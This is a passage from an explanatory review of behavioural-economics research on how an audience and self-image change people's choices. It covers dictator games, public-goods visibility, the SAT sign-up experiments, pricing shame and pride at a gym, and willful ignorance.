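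Economists also disagree about what people compare themselves with. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), an experiment on buying things for show, assumes that a buyer's image depends on their spending relative to their peers'. It compares models based on the group average, conformity and rank. Visibility significantly affected what participants bought. The conformity model predicted that purchases would become smaller and more alike over time, but they did not. Setting the image term to zero in each model could give a researcher different answers about what the same buyers wanted.

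### Fairness and the equal split

Pooling can also occur when people choose an amount instead of answering yes or no. In the dictator game, typically 20 to 30 per cent of dictators give away exactly half. Few give more than half, and in many experiments few give slightly less. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, explain this pattern with two assumptions: people care about fairness to different degrees, and they like others to see them as fair.

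A taste for fairness alone does not lead people to give exactly half. Suppose a dictator has 20 dollars to divide and dislikes an unequal split by t times the square of the gift's distance from 10 dollars, where t is how much this person cares about fairness. If t is 0.5, giving 9.90 instead of 10 bothers the dictator as much as losing half a cent, but saves ten cents. The best gift is 10 − 1/(2t) dollars, or zero if that is negative. This is 8 dollars for t = 0.25, 9 dollars for t = 0.5 and 9.90 for t = 5. The gift stays below 10 dollars however large t is. The model could produce exact halves if we assumed that even the smallest departure from equality bothers people a great deal, but Andreoni and Bernheim regard this as an awkward assumption to make just to fit the data.

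When dictators also want to look fair, those who care more about fairness can distinguish themselves by giving more, because a bigger gift also brings the split closer to the equality they want. This works only up to 10 dollars, half the total. Above that, a bigger gift makes the split unequal again, which fair-minded people dislike more than others do, so a gift of 12 dollars is not a convincing sign of fairness. The most fair-minded dictators therefore all give exactly half. There is a gap just below half because a dictator who gives 9.90 saves only ten cents but looks less fair than everyone who gave 10.

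The theory also implies that the cluster at one half grows when people care more about their image. This fits earlier experiments, in which fewer dictators split equally when even the experimenter could not trace their choices, and many more did when dictators and recipients faced each other.

If Andreoni and Bernheim are right, nobody who splits the money equally in public would choose exactly that split without an image concern. Some would give nearly half and others much less, and their public choices don't show how much each would give. The evidence shows only that image explains some equal splits, because they become rarer under anonymity. Some people may truly want an equal division and feel that even a small departure from it is wrong.

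### Giving dictators something to hide behind

Andreoni and Bernheim tested their theory by keeping the audience but changing what it could infer from a gift. They recruited 120 economics students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and analysed 59 pairs. In each pair, one student, the dictator, was to divide 20 dollars with the other, the recipient, but sometimes chance set the division instead. At the end, everyone in the laboratory saw who the dictators and recipients were and how much each received, but could not see whether chance or the dictator had decided.

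In one condition (29 pairs), chance gave the recipient either 1 dollar or 19 dollars, with equal probability. In the other (30 pairs), it gave either nothing or the full 20 dollars. The experiment included the generous outcomes for balance, because dictators in pilot sessions who knew that chance would favour them had tried to compensate when they made the decision themselves. Each dictator played with four probabilities that chance would intervene, from 0 to 0.75, and decided only after learning that their choice would count.

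When chance never intervened, 69 per cent of dictators in the first condition split the money equally and 3 per cent gave 1 dollar. When it intervened with probability 0.75, only 34 per cent split equally, and 48 per cent gave 1 dollar. Dictators seem to have given 1 dollar more often because an audience could attribute the gift to chance. We can calculate from these figures that chance produced about three quarters of the 1-dollar gifts an audience would see at that probability, so someone who saw one would usually be wrong to blame the dictator.

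The other condition, in which chance could leave the recipient with nothing but never with 1 dollar, makes this explanation more convincing. As the probability of intervention rose, more dictators gave nothing and fewer split equally, but none gave 1 dollar at any probability. In the first condition, by contrast, the share who gave nothing fell from 17 to 10 per cent. Apparently, some selfish dictators were willing to give up a dollar so that the outcome might be blamed on chance.

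This is a cleaner test of social image than sending the observers out of the room, because the dictators' options cost the same at every probability and the same people watched the outcome. But the sample was small and came from one university, and the changes between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 were not statistically significant. Because chance might give 1 dollar, dictators may also have considered 1 dollar an acceptable gift or felt less responsible for a bad outcome.

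The theory doesn't support treating the 34 per cent who still split equally as people who really want equality. Chance never produced a 10-dollar gift, so the audience knew that anyone who gave 10 dollars had chosen to, and an equal split was still a good way to look fair. The experiment gave selfish dictators an excuse but didn't remove the reward for seeming generous, so it can't show what those who still split equally would have done with no image to protect.

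### What a planner can learn from public behaviour

An observer may want to know what a whole society values rather than what one person values. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) models a planner, such as a government, who can make people's contributions to a public good more or less visible. The planner uses the average contribution to judge how much the good is worth, then decides how much to add. Visibility raises contributions but makes the average less informative, because the planner doesn't know exactly how much people care about their image.

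Suppose a city asks residents to donate towards a park. They would give an average of 40 euros each if nobody were watching, and each unit of visibility adds 20 euros because they care about their image. The city's planner knows neither figure and guesses that each unit adds only 15 euros. With no visibility, the planner sees an average of 40 euros and correctly takes that as what residents give unobserved. With one unit, the average rises to 60 euros, and the planner subtracts 15 and estimates unobserved giving at 45. Four units triple the original average to 120 euros, but the planner then subtracts 60 and estimates unobserved giving at 60, which is 50% too high.

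If the planner knew the average image concern exactly, subtracting it would work at any level of visibility. Here people can give any amount, and an extra euro improves everyone's expected image equally, so they don't bunch together as they do in the two-type model. Differences between individuals cancel out in a large population, so all the error comes from uncertainty about the average, and greater visibility multiplies that error.

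Braghieri (2024) tested in a different setting whether an audience makes behaviour less informative, by comparing what college students said about sensitive political topics in private and in public. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* reports that concern for social image made the two differ and that public statements were less informative. An article from Braghieri's university, Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure what do we really think*, estimates the loss of information at 30 to 50 per cent. Braghieri's listeners learn from students' statements, whereas Ali and Bénabou's planner learns from an average, but in both cases an audience makes behaviour a worse guide to what people think in private.

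Ali and Bénabou conclude that a planner who wants both donations and information should allow some privacy, even if publicity costs nothing. The planner should make donations somewhat visible, because people give too little when unobserved, but less visible than if the true image concern would later become known. A planner with good information from another source can use more publicity. As uncertainty about image concerns grows without limit, the best policy approaches complete privacy. Over a middle range, though, greater uncertainty can make more publicity the better choice, because the average donation is already such a poor guide that more publicity loses little information.

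They apply the same reasoning to laws that follow social norms. If fear of stigma keeps people's behaviour fixed while their attitudes change, legislators who judge attitudes by behaviour will be slow to notice the change. In the model, a planner who observes behaviour before setting a legal standard should give that behaviour less weight when people acted under greater scrutiny.

Ali and Bénabou allow for an exception when people make the same choice. More visibility can then sometimes lead some of them to choose differently, which makes behaviour more informative. With the 140-euro offer, for example, everyone kept the cash in private, and only the high types gave in public.

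Even when private contributions are informative, they don't show how much the planner should spend. Each resident may want the city to build a much larger park but give little because the others will pay for most of it. In the model, private giving is useful evidence because it rises when people come to believe that the park is worth more. But the planner still has to work out what the park is worth to everyone who will use it, which is more than residents would donate in private.

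## Running the comparison and pricing the image component

All three rules need data from at least two settings that differ only in who is watching. The experimenter has to decide who the audience is, what it learns and when, how to convince people that the private setting is private, and whether each person chooses once or twice. Each decision can change how much of Ines's behaviour the experimenter attributes to image, and therefore what is left as the residue.

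### Who is watching and what they learn

Ines's audience could be colleagues, strangers or other participants, and the experimenter could tell them her name and her choice or much less. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, reviewed studies of whether people are more generous when observed, and sorted the studies by what an observer could find out. In some, observers learned both what a participant did and who the participant was, from a name or a face. In others, they saw only an identification number beside the amount given. In many, nobody learned anything, and participants saw only a cue such as a picture of staring eyes. Such a picture acts as an audience only if it leads people to believe that someone will learn of their choice.

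The experimenter also has to choose when the audience learns of the decision. If Ines decides alone, knowing that the experimenter will read out her answer afterwards, nobody can praise the charity or watch her while she thinks. Any change in her choice is then more likely to come from how she expects the audience to judge her.

Only the participant's belief about who will see her choice matters, so the experimenter need not reveal it to anyone. Bursztyn and Jensen (2015), in *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, offered school pupils in Los Angeles a free course and gave them one of two sign-up forms. One form promised to keep the decision private from everyone, "including" the other students in the room, and the other differed only in saying "except". Pupils in both groups sat in the same classrooms and signed up in the same way, and the researchers never disclosed who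 had signed up. Some pupils may not have noticed the word, in which case the experiment understates the effect of an audience.

### Making privacy credible

Ines's private form has no name on it, but the experimenter who hands her the 100 euros may still be able to work out what she chose. In this literature, a procedure is single-blind if the experimenter can trace a participant's choices but other participants cannot, and double-blind if neither can. Bradley and colleagues cite a 1996 study of dictator games by the economists Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith as an example of comparing the two.

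A double-blind version of Ines's choice could use envelopes. Ten participants each take an unmarked envelope from a pile and open it behind a screen. It contains ten 10-euro notes and ten blank slips of paper of the same size. Participants take the notes if they want the cash, or the slips if they want to give, and seal the rest in the envelope, which feels the same either way. Everyone drops their envelope into a box and goes home, and the experimenter later pays the charity for each envelope that has money in it.

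The experimenter now learns how many people gave but not who. However, if all ten envelopes came back without money, the experimenter would still know that everyone had kept it. To prevent this, the experimenter can announce beforehand that a few envelopes will contain only paper, so nobody can be sure that a particular person had any money to give.

These precautions may affect people's choices. A participant who sees how much effort goes into secrecy may conclude that the experimenter expects people to keep the money, and may feel freer to do so. A fall in giving would then be partly a response to that hint.

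Participants may also doubt an experimenter who tells them they have an audience. Cañigueral and Hamilton (2019), in *Being watched*, told participants in one part of the experiment that they were answering questions from a charity volunteer over a live video link, and in the other part that they were watching a recording of another volunteer. The order of the two parts varied between participants. Both videos were recordings, so only the participants' beliefs about being seen were meant to differ. But 9 of the 43 people recruited did not believe the link was live. The researchers excluded them, along with two others whose eye-tracking data were poor. Excluding the people who saw through the story makes sense because they didn't believe they had an audience, but it leaves a sample of people who are easier to convince.

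### One choice or two

In Cañigueral and Hamilton's experiment, the remaining 32 participants made choices in both settings. When they thought the volunteer could see them, they accepted an average of 15.1 of 24 requests to donate, compared with 14.3 when they thought they were watching a recording. Their answers to a set of everyday moral dilemmas scored 58 per cent for helpfulness when they felt watched and 53 per cent when they did not. Both differences were borderline statistically significant.

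Having each person choose twice removes differences between people from the comparison, which matters in a sample this small. But, as Goldin warned, the first choice can influence the second. Participants who began with the supposed live link donated about as often afterwards, when they thought nobody could see them. Only those who began with the recording donated more when they felt watched. The evidence for this pattern is weak, but we would expect to see it if people who have been generous in public like to stay consistent.

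Choosing twice also conflicts with double-blind privacy. To tell whether Ines is a switcher, the experimenter must compare her private choice with her public one. Everyone in the room knows who made the public choice, so anyone who can link the two also knows who made the private one. If the private choice is untraceable, the experimenter learns only how many people gave in each setting, which may not reveal how many switched, as the example of 100 people showed. A computer could match the answers, report only the number of switchers and delete the rest, but participants would have to trust it.

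### What else an audience changes

An audience can affect choices for reasons unrelated to image. Besides picking up information about the charity, Ines might have practical reasons to care what others in the room do. In their review of field studies, Bursztyn and Jensen give the example of a student who will go to a study session only if others are going, because studying together is more useful or more fun. They also warn against comparing settings that differ in ways besides whether choices are public, such as a donation request made at work during the day and one made by computer at home in the evening.

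Ines may also expect to deal with the observers again. If a colleague who sees her give is more likely to do her a favour next month, she has a reason to give even if she doesn't care what the colleague thinks of her character. Researchers can limit this motive by using strangers as observers and giving participants new partners in each round.

Participants also try to guess what the experimenter wants, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. If an experimenter asks Ines to stand up and announce her decision, she may give because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. The forms in the Los Angeles schools are less prone to this problem, because a pupil who saw only one form had little reason to suspect that the researchers were studying privacy.

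Finally, some people dislike being watched whatever they are doing. They may rush, or choose whatever gets them out of the room soonest.

### The typical size of the effect

Bradley and colleagues combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with a total of 788,164 participants. The average correlation between being observed and behaving generously was r = 0.141 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175). The correlation would be about this size if 43 of 100 people gave in private and 57 of another 100 gave in public.

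The results varied a great deal from study to study. If we assume that the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread Bradley and colleagues report, about a fifth of them are negative, meaning that observation makes people less generous. The average effect also differed with the design:

| Comparison | Larger effect (r) | Smaller effect (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who only watch, against cues such as pictures of eyes | 0.352 | 0.100 |
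| Choices that can affect how others respond later, against choices that cannot | 0.248 | 0.119 |
| Repeated choices, against a single choice | 0.269 | 0.106 |
| Games in groups, against games such as the dictator game | 0.251 | 0.119 |
| Laboratory, against elsewhere | 0.170 | 0.077 |

The top row rests on only 12 studies with observers who had no other role, and in one of them the observers stood directly behind the participants. Effects were smaller when the observers were experimenters (0.200) or fellow participants (0.154), and neither effect differed reliably from that of cues alone. The second row is consistent with the worry about later dealings, since people had more to gain from a good reputation when others could act on it during the experiment.

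The studies being compared differed in many ways at once. When Bradley and colleagues analysed the significant features together, only the difference between repeated and single choices remained statistically significant. They found no reliable difference between single-blind and double-blind studies, but only 18 effects came from double-blind studies. Their search ended in March 2017, and about 80 per cent of the studies came from Western, industrialised countries.

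In *Green when seen?*, Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020) found no increase in environmentally friendly choices when another person could see them. It was a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers ran the study. In a Belgian laboratory, 176 participants repeatedly chose between a "bicycle" and a "car" for imaginary trips. Choosing the bicycle made them wait 10 to 30 seconds longer, and choosing the car switched on lamps that wasted electricity. About half the participants sat beside a person who could see their screen and the lamps. For the others, a partition blocked that person's view.

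Participants chose the bicycle 61.8 per cent of the time when someone could see them and 65.9 per cent of the time when nobody could. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Lange and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a small one. But the study's confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 0.15 standard deviations, and the average effect in Bradley and colleagues' review is equivalent to about 0.28, so an effect that large seems unlikely in this setting.

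One possible reason is that choosing the car also let participants leave sooner. Those with an observer rated the room as less private and chose faster, which Lange and colleagues take as a sign that they may have wanted to escape. If so, some participants may have chosen the bicycle to look good while others chose the car to get away. The two effects could have cancelled out in the totals, making it look as if the observer made no difference.

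### Audiences that discourage

The sign-up forms in Los Angeles show that the direction of the effect can depend on the audience. Bursztyn and Jensen visited 26 classrooms in four schools in low-income areas and offered 825 pupils a free preparation course for the SAT, a test many American colleges use in admissions. The course normally cost schools about 200 dollars per pupil. Some of the classes were honours classes, which are more demanding, and others were ordinary classes.

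In the ordinary classes, 72 per cent of pupils signed up when promised privacy from classmates, compared with 61 per cent without that promise. In the honours classes, the figures were 92 and 93 per cent. This could mean that honours pupils care less about what classmates think, or that they wanted the course so much that the lack of privacy did not deter them.

To separate the effect of the audience from differences between pupils, Bursztyn and Jensen looked at the 343 pupils who took one to three honours classes and ordinary classes for the rest. Some were in an honours class when the researchers visited, and others were in an ordinary one. Among pupils with the same number of honours classes, the timing of the visit was close to random, so the main difference was which classmates would learn of the decision.

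In private, these pupils signed up at nearly the same rate in ordinary classes (85 per cent) and honours classes (86 per cent). The public form reduced sign-ups by 15 to 17 percentage points in ordinary classes and raised them by 7 to 9 points in honours classes, though the increase was only marginally significant.

Private sign-ups were about the same in honours and ordinary classes. Bursztyn and Jensen treat this as evidence against the idea that pupils simply wanted to take the course with their friends, because private sign-ups should then have been higher in honours classes, where more classmates were likely to take part. The pupils' answers also suggest that image mattered. In ordinary classes, the public form reduced sign-ups by 20 points among pupils who said it was important to be popular, and by a statistically insignificant 4 points among the others.

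These results are good evidence for one part of the private-baseline rule, because the pupils' private choices hardly depended on which room they were in, while their public choices did. The results also show that the agreement rule loses rankings quickly when a researcher adds an audience. Of every 100 pupils who took both kinds of class, at least 15 would sign up in private but not in front of ordinary classmates. At least another 7 would refuse in private but sign up in front of honours classmates. Nobody can be in both groups, so the rule leaves the options of at least 22 pupils unranked, compared with at least 15 if ordinary classmates were the only audience.

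Bursztyn and Jensen also studied a computer program for remedial English and mathematics that began awarding points and showing the names of the top scorers. Correct answers fell by 24 per cent overall and by 40 per cent among pupils previously in the top quarter, mostly because pupils attempted fewer questions. The fall began on the first day. The top pupils may have wanted to keep their names off the screen. But the program also started telling pupils their rank, so this case isolates the effect of an audience less well than the forms do.

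Other field studies have found effects in both directions. Bursztyn and Jensen's review describes an experiment on political donations in which greater visibility to neighbours raised contributions from supporters of the locally dominant party and reduced them from supporters of the minority party. In another study, single women on an MBA course reported less ambition and less willingness to work long hours when they believed that classmates would see their answers. Because careers advisers were going to use the answers in either case, some of the women may have overstated their ambition in the "private" version to impress the advisers, rather than understated it in front of classmates.

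### How much people differ

Average effects do not show how many people care about an audience, or how much each of them cares. Henry and Sonntag (2019), in *Measuring image concern*, designed a game that measures how much each person would pay for anonymity. One participant, the dictator, receives 100 tokens, worth 10 euros, and decides how many to spend on a lottery for a second participant. Each token adds one percentage point to the second participant's chance of winning 50 tokens. A third participant, the observer, learns whether the lottery succeeded but not how much the dictator spent. If it fails, the observer also sees the dictator's photograph, unless the dictator pays to prevent it.

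Before the lottery runs, the dictator states the most they would pay to stay anonymous. If the lottery fails, a computer draws a random price between 0 and 100 tokens. A dictator who bid at least that much pays the price drawn and stays anonymous. Otherwise they pay nothing and the observer sees the photograph. This method, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, gives people a reason to state their true maximum. If anonymity is worth 30 tokens to a dictator, bidding 50 means they might have to pay 40 for it, while bidding 10 means they could miss a chance to buy it for 20.

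Because the observer never learns what the dictator spent, a generous dictator whose lottery fails looks as bad as a selfish one. Under Henry and Sonntag's assumptions, the bid therefore measures concern for image separately from generosity. Among 101 dictators in Paris, 40 per cent bid nothing and more than 22 per cent bid over 20 tokens. Those who bid more agreed more strongly that it was important to them not to be seen as selfish.

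The same people then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Players cooperated 30 per cent of the time without observers and 53 per cent with them. When nobody was watching, those who had bid more for anonymity cooperated less. Henry and Sonntag suggest that people with strong image concerns may be less altruistic, though such people may also have expected less cooperation from their partners.

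This pattern creates a problem for researchers who have only public data and correct it by subtracting an average image effect. Suppose two players cooperate equally often in front of observers, but only one cares much about image. Subtracting the same amount from both will make the estimate of private cooperation too high for the image-conscious player and too low for the other.

### Pricing recognition at each level of attendance

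Henry and Sonntag measured only what people would pay to avoid looking bad. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, measured what people would pay either to be recognised or to avoid being recognised. Their first experiment took place at two North Carolina branches of the YMCA, a charity that runs gyms. For one month in 2017, a donor gave the charity $2 for each day a participating member attended. Some participants also joined a recognition scheme. At the end of the month, everyone in the scheme would receive an email listing its members' names, attendance and amounts raised.

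Before the month began, participants answered questions about 11 levels of attendance, from no visits to 23 or more. For each level, they said whether they would want to be in the scheme if they attended that often, and how much of an 8-dollar reward they would give up for that choice. The researchers used a version of the same random-price mechanism, so each answer gives a price between −8 and 8 dollars. A member might pay 3 dollars to stay out of the scheme after one visit and 2 dollars to be in it after fifteen.

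Members overestimated how often they would attend, so a single price would have reflected a better attendance record than the email would eventually show. Asking for a price at every attendance level avoids this problem.

There was only a 10 per cent chance that members' answers would determine who joined the scheme. Otherwise, the researchers assigned members at random so that they could compare attendance with and without recognition. Random assignment also protected members whose names were missing from the email. If everyone had chosen for themselves, readers might have guessed that the missing members had something to hide.

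In the August 2020 revision of the working paper, Butera and colleagues report that recognition raised attendance by about 1.2 visits, or 17 per cent, from an average of about 7. The increase was not quite statistically significant on its own but became highly significant once they controlled for past attendance. For at least one level of attendance, 93 per cent of participants would pay to join or avoid the scheme.

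The average price rose from about −2 dollars for no visits to about 2 dollars for the highest attendance. It rose more steeply, from about −4 to 4 dollars, when the researchers used only attendance levels close to what each member expected. The price was near zero at about three visits, the average for all members of the two branches and a figure participants had seen. A group of 31 participants instead valued recognition most at about seven visits and much less above that, as if they preferred not to stand out.

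Butera and colleagues combined these prices with actual attendance to estimate who gained and who lost. The quarter of participants with the lowest attendance lost on average, while the half with the highest attendance gained. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But participants had been attending almost twice as often as the average member, so few of them looked bad by comparison. The researchers predict that a scheme covering all members would do more harm than good, and that paying people to attend would probably achieve the same increase in attendance more efficiently.

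The prices have two limitations as a measure of image. Members of the scheme also learned how often others attended, and some may have been paying for that information. Since each visit also raised money for charity, a member with a good record might have looked healthy, generous or both.

### Using the price to predict responses to money

Butera and colleagues ran further experiments online in April 2020, with users of a paid-research website, students at Berkeley and students in a business course at Boston University. Participants raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys. They each did one round anonymously, one anonymously but with pay for themselves, and one in which other participants would see their photograph, the amount they raised and their rank. Compared with the anonymous round, recognition raised contributions by 13 per cent among website users and Boston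 students, and by 14 per cent among Berkeley students. In all three groups, the lowest-performing quarter would on average pay to avoid recognition, and the highest-performing quarter would pay to receive it.

The paid round made it possible to test whether the prices were consistent with members' behaviour. Suppose that each extra gym visit makes a place on the list worth 50 cents more to a member, and that the list leads this member to make one extra visit. If the price is right and the member treats image like any other reward, paying 50 cents in cash for each visit should also produce about one extra visit. Butera and colleagues used signalling models to make this kind of prediction from people's prices and their response to recognition, then compared it with the response to money.

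In all four samples, the models predicted a slightly larger response to money than the researchers found, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is a demanding test for the online experiments, because the researchers had not used that response to calculate the prediction. The YMCA test is weaker because the researchers could not vary payment at random, so they compared the prediction with members' own forecasts of how they would respond.

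Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the button-pressing results from the original data and confirmed that they were robust. The replication concentrated on the button-pressing experiments, so it adds less support for the YMCA results. It also did not test whether new participants would behave the same way.

### What the price adds to the comparison

Prices can show how strong a private preference is. Suppose Ines would pay up to 30 euros for the people in the room to learn that she gave, rather than learn nothing, and up to 25 euros to keep them from learning that she took the cash. Giving is then 55 euros more attractive to her in public than in private. She takes the 100 euros when alone, so the donation itself is worth less than 100 euros to her. She gives in public, so it must be worth at least 45 euros. Without knowing what she would pay, we could infer only the upper limit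 from her choices.

This calculation assumes that the donation is worth the same to her in both settings and that her concern for image adds to that value. It also applies only to the audience she had in mind when she named her prices. Butera and colleagues give the example of a member who attends four times in a month. She looks good if the average is 3.5 visits, but bad if recognition leads everyone to attend more and the average rises to 4.5.

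Pricing one source of image also does not remove the others. The seven or so monthly visits that YMCA members made without the scheme are not a private baseline, because staff checked their cards at the door and other people in the gym could see them. Subtracting the 1.2 extra visits removes only the effect of the email.

The price also leaves open whether image is part of what Ines really wants, since paying 30 euros to be seen giving is a choice too. But it does show whether the audience makes her better or worse off, which her two choices cannot. Suppose the donation is worth 80 euros to her and the 55 euros is all pride, so that she would pay that much to be known as a giver and nothing to avoid being known as a keeper. She gives in public, which leaves her 20 euros worse off than if she had taken the cash alone, but 35 euros better off once her image is counted, so she would pay up to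 35 euros to have the audience there. Now suppose the 55 euros is all shame. She still gives in public, but only to avoid looking bad, and she ends up 20 euros worse off than if she had taken the cash alone, so she would pay up to 20 euros to have the audience leave. In both cases she takes the cash in private and gives in public, so a researcher who had only those two choices would assign her the same residue.

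## Checking whether the private condition removes every audience

A screen and an unmarked envelope can hide Ines's choice from everyone else, but she will still know what she did, so her self-image can affect what she chooses.

### Signalling to oneself

Ines could learn about her character from her own choice, even though she knows at the time why she is making it. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the economic research on this, including models of self-signalling by Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec and by Bénabou and Tirole, one of them from 2011, in which people forget their motives more easily than their actions. When Ines chooses, she can feel how much she cares about the patients. Later that feeling fades, but she remembers what she did, so she has to judge herself by her action, much as a stranger would. If she foresees this, she has an extra reason to give.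 She would not have this reason if she could recall her motives perfectly, because she would then learn nothing new from her action.

Even in a perfectly private room, µ in the payoff formula can be above zero, because Ines's later self is an observer. In the earlier example, 50 high types value the donation at 120 euros and 50 low types value it at 60. If self-image alone makes µ equal to 1, 75 of them give in private, although only 50 would give if they had no image concern. The private-baseline rule would wrongly classify 25 low types as preferring the donation. If an audience raises µ to 1.5, all 100 give. A researcher who compared the two settings would attribute only the 25 additional gifts to image, although 50 gifts depend on it.

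People may want to think well of themselves because it is pleasant, or because confidence helps them persevere. Bénabou and Henkel add that people find it easier to convince others that they have a quality when they believe it themselves. Ines might therefore protect her self-image partly to convince audiences she will meet later.

There is some evidence that people remember their own conduct selectively. In one study in the review, participants in dictator games remembered giving more than they had, but this bias disappeared when a computer had chosen for them. The finding is also a problem for the theory, because people who can forget a selfish act have less reason to avoid one.

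Direct tests of self-signalling have had mixed results. In one experiment, participants made a donation decision and then received a bracelet, which some of them had to keep wearing for two weeks to earn a bonus. Wearing the bracelet should have reminded them of their decision and so made a selfish choice more damaging to their self-image, but those who had to keep wearing it were no more generous than the others. Another experiment carried out dictators' choices with a probability of only one third, so they could look good to themselves while expecting to give up less money. Giving rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

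A field experiment in Pakistan found stronger signs of a private concern with identity. Researchers offered men a bonus worth about a fifth of a day's wage for anonymously ticking a box to thank the United States government. Between 25 and 33 per cent refused. Fewer refused when others would see their answers, so fear of exposure doesn't explain the private refusals. Bénabou and Henkel attribute them to self-image, although some of the men may have objected to saying something they didn't mean.

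### Declining free information

If people are generous in private because they care about others, they should want to know how their choices affect other people. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), using a dictator game with two options. The dictator always earned a dollar more from option A, but the recipient's payoff depended on which of two equally likely cases applied.

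| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more. Other dictators didn't know whether their interests conflicted with the recipient's, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked, and of those who didn't, 87 per cent chose A.

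An uninformed dictator who picks A does no harm on average, since the recipient can expect 3 dollars from either option. The harm comes from not clicking, because a dictator who would choose B when interests conflict could click to learn whether they do, and choose A if they don't. If the two groups of dictators were alike, at least 18 per cent would have been generous when informed but declined the information (74 + 44 − 100). This figure is very rough because only 19 dictators chose with full information and only 32 had the button.

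Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others". Their experimenters could still link choices to people when paying them, so concern for social image could still have affected the choices. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ran a double-blind version and confirmed the result. According to Bénabou and Henkel, 53 per cent of participants in that version avoided information about how their choices affected others. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided such information when it was easily available. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

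Avoiding the information is itself a sign of selfishness. In Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele's self-signalling model, it damages self-image, but less than knowingly taking the money would. People who are neither very generous nor completely selfish may therefore prefer not to look. In a related experiment, Grossman found that ignorance almost disappeared when dictators had to choose it actively instead of leaving the button alone. A small cost also reduces avoidance. When participants could open an envelope that might contain a 10-dollar donation, nearly half left it closed if opening it was free, but about 30 per cent did if leaving it closed cost them 10 cents.

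Some people probably don't click because they aren't paying attention. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler changed the game so that the dictator's payoff went to a third person. Dictators then gained nothing by remaining ignorant, but many still didn't click. By comparing the two versions, they estimated that self-image explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance in the original game.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed the same people through several decisions. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 per cent left the charity's payoff hidden. When they divided money between two charities, 20.4 per cent left one charity's payoff hidden, although they had no selfish choice to excuse. Even when one option was plainly better for the charities, 13.5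 per cent didn't look.

Only about 21 per cent of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake fitted the image-protecting pattern. These participants chose to see the information in the other two situations, and were generous when they had it but selfish when they could avoid it. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that many of the others were inattentive or disliked making trade-offs. They inferred these motives from patterns of choice, so the percentages are approximate.

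Even the lower estimates are a problem for the private-baseline rule. Ines might give if her form described the patients, but take the cash if she had to turn the page to read about them. Nobody would be watching in either case, but leaving the page unturned would make it easier for her to avoid thinking badly of herself.

### Choosing in front of one's own face

Falk (2017), in *Facing Yourself*, tried to strengthen self-image concerns without adding an observer. In closed cubicles at the University of Bonn, 287 students decided whether to earn 8 euros by having another participant receive a painful but medically harmless electric shock. Some saw live video of their own face while they read the instructions and chose. Others saw no video or a silent recording of a television newsreader.

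Of those who saw themselves, 54 per cent chose the shock, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw no video and 68 per cent of those who saw the newsreader. Both differences were statistically significant. The newsreader condition makes it less likely that the effect came from distraction or from seeing a pair of eyes.

Students who saw themselves on a live camera may still have suspected that others could see them, although they were told that nobody could and that the computer would not store the video. Falk's published version of *Facing yourself* (2021) added a condition with a mirror, which raises less suspicion. According to Bénabou and Henkel, the mirror also made students less likely to choose the shock.

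If the three groups were alike, at least 18 of every 100 students would choose differently depending on whether they saw their own face. The agreement rule would leave those students' options unranked if it counted both settings. The private-baseline rule would need some way to choose between the settings, and neither is obviously the normal one, because people don't usually make decisions while watching themselves or in empty cubicles.

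### Saving a life or taking 100 euros

The donation experiment by Bénabou and colleagues shows that the way a researcher asks a question can also change how much image affects the answer. In 36 sessions in Bonn, 697 participants could take money or have the researchers donate 350 euros to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. The donation would pay to treat five patients, which the researchers calculated would save one life on average.

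Half the participants answered one direct question, whether to take 100 euros or make the donation. The others filled in a price list, saying for each of 21 amounts from 0 to 200 euros whether they would take the money or donate. The computer would then draw one amount at random and carry out their choice for it. In each session, the researchers carried out the decisions of only one randomly selected pair of participants.

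In the double-blind condition, a randomly chosen participant who made no decisions handed out the payments in sealed envelopes. Each of the other participants had an anonymous partner in the same session, and partners saw each other's choices at the end. These choices count as private because nobody could connect them with a person, but participants still knew that their partner would see what they chose. In the observed condition, participants had to read their decisions aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how generous they were.

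The table shows the percentage who chose the donation over 100 euros.

| Condition | Direct question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Double-blind | 58.8 | 48.3 |
| Observed | 62.5 | 71.9 |

In private, more people gave when asked directly than on the price list, but the reverse was true in front of the committee. Neither difference is quite statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.065 in private and 0.070 when observed), and Bénabou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

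There is stronger evidence that the effect of observation depends on the method. The committee raised giving by only 3.7 points under the direct question, which could easily be due to chance, but by 23.6 points on the price list. The difference between these two effects is significant at the 1 per cent level. A researcher who used only one method could therefore conclude either that image hardly matters to this decision or that it matters a great deal, depending on the method chosen.

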